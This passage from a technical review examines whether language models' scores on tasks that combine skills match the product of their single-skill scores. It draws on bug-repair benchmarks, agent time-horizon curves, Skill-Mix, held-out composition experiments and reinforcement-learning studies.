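| Bugs, Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5 | 17.5 (18.9) | 6.5 (8.2) | not tested |
| Bugs, Kimi-K3 | 82.0 | 61.5 (67.2) | 43.5 (55.1) | not tested |
| Bugs, GPT-5.6-Sol | 100.0 | 86.5 (100) | 78.6 (100) | not tested |
| Proofs, Kimi-K3 | 87.9 | 69.6 (77.3) | 57.9 (67.9) | 0.0 (27.5) |
| Proofs, GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.0 | 69.0 (88.4) | 35.0 (83.1) | 0.0 (53.9) |
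| Running time, GPT-5.6-Sol | 68.8 | 65.0 (47.3) | 57.5 (32.6) | 35.0 (2.4) |

On bug repair, the weakest model's score matches the product, and the strongest model's score falls well below it. GPT-5.6-Sol's shortfall is too large for sampling error to explain. Kimi-K3's shortfall is less certain. Its score of 82% comes from 200 tasks, so the prediction for three bugs could be anywhere from about 45% to 67%.

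Fang and colleagues call a failure "interference" if the model fixed every bug in the group separately but failed on the group. Interference accounted for all of GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, 39% of Kimi-K3's and 8% of Qwen3.5-9B's. They conclude that strong models fail mainly because of composition. But GPT-5.6-Sol fixed every bug when tested alone, so all its failures on groups counted as interference by definition. The share would rise with single-bug accuracy even if combining bugs disrupted every model equally. The bugs in a group also share files, and the model isn't told how many there are, so the group requires searching that the single-bug tasks may not.

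The running-time scores are far above the product because the answer is one of seven labels. A model can choose the right label without analysing every part correctly, so the task doesn't meet the rule's first assumption. A long task with few possible answers can therefore make a model seem better at combining skills than it is.

None of these experiments directly tests Y ≈ Xᵏ for questions like those in MATH². *R-Horizon* chains whole problems, each of which may need several skills, and the coding tasks require extra work to connect their parts. No one seems to have published a set of fused maths questions that each need three or more separately measured skills.

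### Success curves for agents

Researchers also fit decay curves to the results of AI agents, which use tools such as a command line to work through long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, measures a task's length by how long a person takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

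*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. The success rate then halves each time the task length grows by a fixed amount, just as pᵏ halves after a fixed number of steps. Under this model, the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, should be about a third of the 50% horizon, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32. METR found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so agents failed more short tasks than a constant rate would predict from their 50% horizon.

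Ord had proposed that agents have a half-life, which implies a constant failure rate during a task. Zhao recounts that later analyses fitted curves in which this rate declines, and that Ord accepted that agents probably don't have a half-life. Zhao proves that such curves can't establish that the rate declines during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce exactly the same curve. A mixture in which every task's failure rate rises can also produce it.

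Repeated runs of the same task can show whether tasks of similar length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds on half the tasks of a certain length. Two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time if all the tasks are equally hard, but half the time if the agent always solves half of them and never solves the rest. One analysis that Zhao cites found that an agent's runs at a METR task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Tasks of similar length evidently differ a lot in difficulty.

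After allowing for such differences, Zhao found no evidence that failure rates decline within tasks, and some evidence that they rise for the strongest agents. The evidence of a rise disappeared in the newer data when Zhao used only tasks whose lengths were measured by timing people. It also depends on assuming that the start of a long task is as hard as a complete short one, which was false in the experiment with lists of numbers. The data aren't enough to determine how an agent's failure rate changes during a task.

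### When a first error is not final

The formula pᵏ assumes that any error makes the final answer wrong. If a model corrects a fraction r of its errors, its success rate per step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. With p = 0.98 and half of all errors corrected, the success rate per step is 99%, and accuracy on 20 steps rises from 67% to 82%.

Correcting mistakes raises a model's score on a long task above the product only if the task offers chances to correct that the single questions don't. If the model also checks its work on single questions, its measured accuracy of 98% already includes those corrections. A long task can offer extra chances when a later result looks absurd, or when a program fails a test and the model can go back.

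Checking after every part helps much more than checking only at the end. If a task has 20 parts and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes 12% of tasks without a check. Now suppose a perfect check allows one retry. If the check comes only at the end and the model has to start again, it completes 23% of tasks, or 1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)², by the formula that Liu and colleagues give for repeated attempts. If the check follows every part, each part succeeds 99% of the time and the model completes 82% of tasks.

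Models do not reliably make such checks themselves. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the running total at every turn, Gemma 3 models improved at first but reached their context limit sooner. Qwen3 models with reasoning hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. In *R-Horizon*, models often reflected on the problem they were working on, but for more than half of the problems they never looked back at an earlier one.

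Agents get more help from their environment. METR compared small samples of failed runs and found that newer agents adapted to mistakes much better than an earlier GPT-4 agent, which tended to repeat actions that had failed. The newer agents still had trouble in environments without clear feedback. Even good feedback has limits. In the proof tasks, a program checked GPT-5.6-Sol's proofs and the model could revise them, but every failed attempt at a chain of two or three functions had reached the tenth round of repairs.

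Correct intermediate results can also help by letting a model start fresh. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the true result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the error rate returned to about its level on a short task. The new prompt also had shorter lists and none of the earlier reasoning, so the correct starting value was not the only change.

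## Judging whether a model can combine skills in new ways

A model's scores can fit the product rule very closely even on questions it has already seen. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports Qwen2.5-7B's scores on MATH questions, grouped by how many skills each question needs. The model solved 56% of the questions that need two skills, 43% of those that need three, 32% of those that need four and 23% of those that need five. If it applied every skill correctly 74.8% of the time, the product rule would give 56%, 42%, 31% and 23%.

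These scores fit the conjecture Y ≈ Xᵏ very well, but they give it only weak support, because questions that need more skills may also be harder in other ways, and there is no one-skill score from which to estimate X independently. The scores are also not evidence that the models combine skills in new ways, since Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this family of models memorised many MATH questions. Even on a very familiar combination, a model can make a mistake in either part, and if those mistakes are independent, its score will equal the product of its scores on the parts.

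A model that scores below the product may still be able to combine skills in new ways. Suppose a model with 90% accuracy on each of two skills correctly answers 60% of questions on a combination it has never seen. Its score is 21 points below the product of 81%, but the model can't have reached 60% by remembering the combination.

### Reaching the answer without the intermediate step

A model can also answer a composed question correctly without working out its parts. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for this inside Llama 3 3B, using two-step tasks that the model had to answer without written reasoning. One task is to translate the opposite of an English word into Spanish. For example, the opposite of "bogus" is "authentic", so the answer is "auténtico". Another task is to give the birth year of a film's director.

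A language model processes its input in a series of layers. The researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state at each layer into a ranking of possible next words. They then checked how high the intermediate answer ranked. They used only questions whose steps the model could do separately. On the antonym task, the English opposite rose in the ranking before the Spanish word did. On the film task, the director's name never showed up clearly, even when the birth year was right. In 82% of questions, the signal of the intermediate answer was either strong or almost absent.

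The model reached correct answers by both routes, and the strength of the intermediate signal explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks. How the model represents words, each as a long list of numbers, better predicted which route it took. For some tasks, adding one fixed list of numbers to the input's representation gives roughly the final answer's representation, and on those tasks the model tended to skip the intermediate step. How well this addition worked explained 65% of the variation between tasks in the strength of the intermediate signal.

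The direct route isn't necessarily memorisation, since the researchers fitted each shift to 100 examples and then tested it on others. But a model that takes this route isn't using the two skills in turn, so there is no particular reason to expect its accuracy to equal the product of its scores on them. Failing to find the director's name with the logit lens is weaker evidence than finding it, because the model could store the name in a form that the lens can't read. However, a second decoding method and an experiment that altered the internal representations gave similar results.

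### Counting combinations

Most developers keep their training data private, but counting can still show that some skill combinations must be new to a model. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) points out that the number of combinations of k skills grows roughly as the kth power of the number of skills, and soon exceeds the size of any training set.

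For example, 10,000 skills form about 4 × 10¹⁴ sets of four. Suppose the training data contain 50 billion passages, each using ten skills. Each passage then contains 210 sets of four, so the passages contain at most about 10¹³ different sets, or 2.5% of the total. If a model succeeds on 10% of randomly chosen sets, at least three quarters of its successes must involve sets that appear in no training passage.

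Counting can't show that a pair of skills is new, because the same training data could contain every pair of the 10,000 skills about 45,000 times. The 114 skills listed for MATH form only 6,441 pairs, so pairing them at random can't show that the combinations in MATH² are new.

Arora and Goyal also give a theoretical reason to expect models to learn new combinations of skills as they grow. They assume that each passage of text requires a random set of skills, and that a model's errors on comprehension questions fall in proportion to the avoidable part of its error in predicting text. Joining two passages doubles both the number of skills and the expected errors, so a larger model that makes half as many errors does as well on joined passages as the smaller model did on single ones. They then treat the skills in a joined passage as random pairs and prove that the larger model's guaranteed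 competence on pairs equals the smaller model's on single skills. Halving the avoidable error takes roughly a tenfold increase in both model size and training data.

The product rule gives almost the same answer. If a model's error rate on each skill falls from 20% to 10%, its predicted accuracy on pairs is 81%, close to its earlier 80% accuracy on single skills.

The proof depends heavily on the assumption that skills mix at random. In real text, a passage that calls for legal reasoning is more likely to need knowledge of contracts than of chess. Arora and Goyal allow for separate bodies of text on different subjects, but they still assume random mixing within each. They also don't specify what combining skills involves. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real model succeeds on random combinations.

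### The Skill-Mix test

Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora, ran such an experiment in *Skill-Mix* (2023). They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. The model had to illustrate k random skills in a text of at most k − 1 sentences on a random topic, so it couldn't give each skill its own sentence. In one example, GPT-4 had to use metaphor, self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and common-knowledge physics in a text about duelling. It described the duel as a "dance with steel" and called victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground".

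GPT-4 also did the main grading. A text earned full marks if it used every skill properly, stayed on topic, made sense and kept to the length limit. Each model wrote three texts per combination, and only the best one counted. In a stricter version, the researchers dropped combinations that included any of the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text mentioned it by name.

To estimate how many combinations were new, they multiplied the frequencies of the skills and the topic by the size of the training data. They put the average frequency of the less common skills at no more than 1.44%, that of the topics at no more than 0.22%, and the number of sentences at no more than 50 billion. A particular combination of k skills and a topic should therefore appear at most about

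0.0144ᵏ × 0.0022 × 5 × 10¹⁰

times on average. The table compares this number with GPT-4's scores.

| Skills, k | GPT-4, main version (%) | GPT-4, stricter version (%) | Average appearances per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94 | 95 | 22,800 |
| 3 | 68 | 66 | 330 |
| 4 | 52 | 48 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 36 | 12 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 29 | 8 | 0.001 |

With five skills, at most 7% of the combinations can have appeared in the training data. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so at least two fifths of its successes were on new combinations. With six skills, nearly all of its successes were on new combinations. With four skills or fewer, the calculation gives no evidence that any were new.

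The five-skill result is fragile. Random sampling would leave only about 39 of the 100 five-skill combinations free of common skills, so a score of 12% probably means about five successes. A model with a true success rate of 6%, below the 7% limit, would have about a one-in-twelve chance of five or more successes. The argument also relies on frequencies from RedPajama, a public collection of text, because GPT-4's training data are secret. If the real data were ten times larger, the five-skill limit would rise to 68% and the argument would fail.

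The six-skill result would hold even with a much larger error in the estimated frequency of skill combinations. Six-skill combinations would have to be about 80 times more common than the researchers estimated to account for GPT-4's score. Their estimate assumes that skills occur independently, which they verified only for pairs. The small sample and the grading are more serious worries. GPT-4 succeeded on 8% of about 32 combinations, which is only two or three, and it graded its own texts. Yu and colleagues found that models tend to favour their own family. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B gave itself full marks on 90% of pairs, while GPT-4 gave it full marks on 28%. Human grading wasn't obviously better, since five human graders disagreed with each other more than their average disagreed with GPT-4.

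Even if a set of six skills is new to GPT-4, the model may have seen all 15 pairs within it. Success on the set shows that GPT-4 could combine more skills at once than it had seen combined before, but not that it could combine two skills it had never seen together.

GPT-4 also seems to fall below the product rule on this test. It scored 94% on pairs of skills, counting the best of three texts. If all combinations of the same size are equally hard, that implies a 61% success rate per text. The product rule would then predict scores of 75% for four skills and 54% for six, but GPT-4 scored 52% and 29%. If the six-skill successes are genuine, GPT-4 was combining skills in new ways but losing accuracy in doing so.

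The 2023 scores are out of date. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored 53% on pairs of skills and 8% on sets of four. By 2025, Yin and colleagues had trained the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to score 49% on a simplified two-skill version, although they used a different grader and counted only one text per question.

### Holding combinations out of training

Training a model without certain combinations gives far better evidence that they are new to it than estimating how often they occur in its training data. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) is an early example. It trained a small model to carry out sequences of five steps, each of which applied one of four functions or made no change, giving 5⁵, or 3,125, possible sequences. Training on 30 to 100 of these was enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the unseen ones, but training only on single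 functions was not.

Yin and colleagues tried to get models to combine skills by training them on single skills and changing the format of the worked solutions. One of their letter tasks is to find the letter that follows the last letter of a sequence, and another is to multiply a letter's numerical computer code. Given a sequence ending in s, a model combining the two might find t, whose code is 116, and multiply by 5 to get 580. In the standard format, each training solution directly followed its question. The composable format sometimes put random letters between the two, so that the model learned to start a solution after other text.

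The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. None of the training examples combined two skills. The products use scores from models trained on one skill at a time, so they are only approximate baselines for the models trained on both.

| Test combination | Training format | Product (%) | Observed (%) | Replies using both taught methods (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter, then multiply | Standard | 89.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
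| Next letter, then multiply | Composable | 99.1 | 96.3 | 98.9 |
| Join letters, then next letter | Standard | 69.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 |
| Join letters, then next letter | Composable | 76.8 | 63.3 | 85.9 |
| Join letters, then multiply | Standard | 76.6 | 72.1 | 32.1 |
| Join letters, then multiply | Composable | 77.1 | 74.3 | 81.3 |
| Literary and rhetorical skills | Standard | 54.7 | 42.0 | 37.6 |
| Literary and rhetorical skills | Composable | 59.5 | 49.0 | 42.0 |

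On the first combination, both models had learned both skills, but the standard one used only the multiplication method. The product of its component scores would have been wrong by 85 points. Some of the composable model's advantage came from the test program, which inserted a marker prompting it to begin a second solution. The format was also not enough for an older model, Llama 2 7B, which scored 18.7% on this combination, although the product of its component scores was 81.7%.

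The third combination shows that a model can score close to the product without clearly using both skills. With standard training, the model scored within 5 points of the product, but only 32% of its replies showed both of the methods it had learned. At least 40% of its replies must therefore have been right without showing both. The researchers searched for fixed patterns of words, so the model may have done the missing step in other words or without writing it down.

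### Rewarding composed answers

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if the training includes some composed problems. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama 3.1 8B 25 functions that transform strings of letters. One removes adjacent repeats and another removes vowels, so applying them in turn changes "tiheass" to "tiheas" and then to "ths". The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, and the model had to apply them from memory.

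After this first stage, the researchers split the functions into two groups. They trained the model further on one group and tested it on compositions from the other. The model therefore knew every function in the test but had never seen any of them in a composition.

| Further training | Accuracy on pairs (%) | Accuracy on triples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
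| Imitating its own correct answers on pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |
| Product, assuming 90% on each function | 81 | 73 |

The 90% is roughly the single-function accuracy of the model in the first row. Knowing the functions was clearly not enough for that model to combine them. The model in the third row was tested on combinations that its training had excluded. It scored well below the product but far above the others, so it is a good example of a model that can combine skills in new ways despite a shortfall.

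The kinds of mistake models made on triples also changed after reinforcement learning on pairs. Models without that training usually ignored part of the composition or misread its structure. The model with it never ignored the composition and mostly made mistakes in applying individual functions. Part of the remaining gap may therefore arise because functions are harder to apply inside a composition, for example when an earlier function has made the string longer.

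*Debugging code world models* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. It tested models trained to predict what a program does when run. On 15 string functions, the models averaged 95.3% accuracy when each function was tested alone. Their accuracy was 75% on pairs of these functions and 25% on compositions of five, while the products of the separate accuracies are 91% and 79%. The 15 functions were chosen because the models got at least nine out of ten answers right on each. This will have inflated the 95.3% somewhat, but not enough to explain the 54-point gap between 79% and 25%. On compositions of five functions that worked with numbers, lists and other kinds of data, the models got all 70 test cases right. They could therefore follow a nested structure, and the difficulty seems to lie in handling strings.

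Training on composed string problems also helped on a different task. Yuan and colleagues gave a model basic training on Countdown, the puzzle that Park and colleagues used, and it solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on composed string problems, with no further Countdown training, it solved 35%. A model with the same string training but no Countdown training failed completely. So some of what the model learned about combining skills wasn't tied to particular functions, but it helped only when the model already had the component skills.

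### How much composed training a model needs

Later studies mostly agree that practising skills separately is not enough for a model to learn to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list. Training on single operations did little for sequences of operations, while training on sequences also helped with single operations. The gap was largest when a model had to work through separate branches and then merge the results. All the models were almost perfect on the single operations in these tasks, but the model trained only on single operations fell to nearly zero on the full task as it got longer. Sun and colleagues had found a similar pattern in competition-style mathematics, where training on separate skills improved performance on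 harder versions of the same problems but did much less for problems that required integrating two skills.

Researchers disagree more about whether reinforcement learning can create the ability to combine skills or only extend it. *Select and Improve* (2026) used problems that chained several calculations in a finite number system. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had already been trained to imitate some two-part examples. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. The paper describes this as in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

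The difference may come from where training started. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model sometimes got right. A model that has never combined anything will rarely complete a chain of three to five parts by luck. Consistent with this, Shin and colleagues report that a short period of training on composed answers helped reinforcement learning on tasks where the model rarely succeeded on its own.

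Once a model can handle pairs, it can often handle longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems joined into one prompt and tested them on prompts with three. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 74%, compared with 46% after reinforcement learning on single problems. Because these are natural problems, the result is more relevant to mathematics than the string experiments are, but the models may have seen similar combinations before.

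Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided that uncertainty by training a model from scratch on a small artificial language of rewriting rules, so they knew all of its training data. After reinforcement learning, the model solved held-out problems that it had rarely solved before, even with many more attempts. The reinforcement learning therefore probably did more than make the model choose answers it could already produce.

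A model can do well on unseen combinations overall and still fail on some types. In one experiment by Shin and colleagues, a model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. It learned from long strings made by joining two shorter ones, with labels taken from its own answers to the halves. Its accuracy was high overall but almost zero when the longest run crossed the join and was three symbols longer than any run in either half. The training labels could not include such answers because they were based only on the separate halves.

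### Following one model through training

Measuring one model repeatedly as it learns avoids the differences between finished models that complicate comparisons like those on MATH². In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa and colleagues (2023) did this with image models and found that the ability to produce new combinations followed the product of the component abilities.

Multiplying component scores can make steady progress look sudden. If a model's accuracy on each of three components rises from 30% to 50%, then 70%, then 90%, the product rises from 3% to 13%, then 34%, then 73%. An evaluator who saw only the composed scores might think a new ability had appeared late in training, when the components had been improving all along.

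If composed accuracy equals the product of the component accuracies throughout one training run, that is better evidence for the rule than the same pattern across unrelated models. But the pattern could also appear because the model learns easy images before hard ones. It also doesn't always hold. When Yuan and colleagues trained their model on single functions, accuracy on those functions peaked at about 90% while accuracy on pairs stayed below 25% throughout. Component skills may determine how quickly composed accuracy improves in one system but have little effect in another that hasn't learned to combine them.

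### Evidence for each claim

The three claims that a composed score might support need different comparisons.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Use of the product |
|---|---|---|
| The question needs both skills | Models that lack either skill fail, even if they are good at the other | Weak check, and only if the components are equally hard in both tests |
| Combining costs nothing | Models succeed whenever they can do both components of that same question | Main comparison, if successes are independent or the evaluator measures how they coincide |
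| New combinations work | Models succeed on combinations that their training excluded | Measures how much accuracy they lose, not whether the combination is new |

For the first claim, the Countdown experiment is a useful example because the model without Countdown training had learned to combine skills but lacked the component skills, and it failed. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes a more systematic design in which researchers remove every training problem that involves a chosen function, then add the function back either alone or in combinations. Divisibility is hard to remove from a large commercial model, so reading the questions remains the practical check for MATH².

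The second claim doesn't require the combination to be new. An evaluator can measure how reliably a model combines divisibility with digit sums whether or not the model practised that combination in training. Yin and colleagues' composable model comes close to combining skills without losing accuracy. On its best combination, it scored 96.3%, against a product of 99.1% for the component scores. This suggests a combination factor of about 0.97, if the components were as hard together as they were separately.

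For the third claim, the right baseline is the score of a model that can't combine the skills. That score is usually near zero when the answer is an exact string or number, so 30% on combinations excluded from training can be convincing if a similar model without training on compositions gets almost none right. The evaluator also has to say what was new about the test combinations. The small model that learned sequences of five functions had seen its functions in other sequences, while Yuan and colleagues' model had never seen its test functions in any composition, which is a harder test. *Composition-RL* mainly tested longer combinations.

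MATH² can't meet this standard with models whose training data are secret. With an open model, researchers could search the training data for questions that combine the same two skills as each test question, and compare scores on pairs that appear often with scores on pairs that never appear. If the product fit the scores similarly well in both groups, that would be much better evidence of compositional generalisation than a close fit over the whole set.
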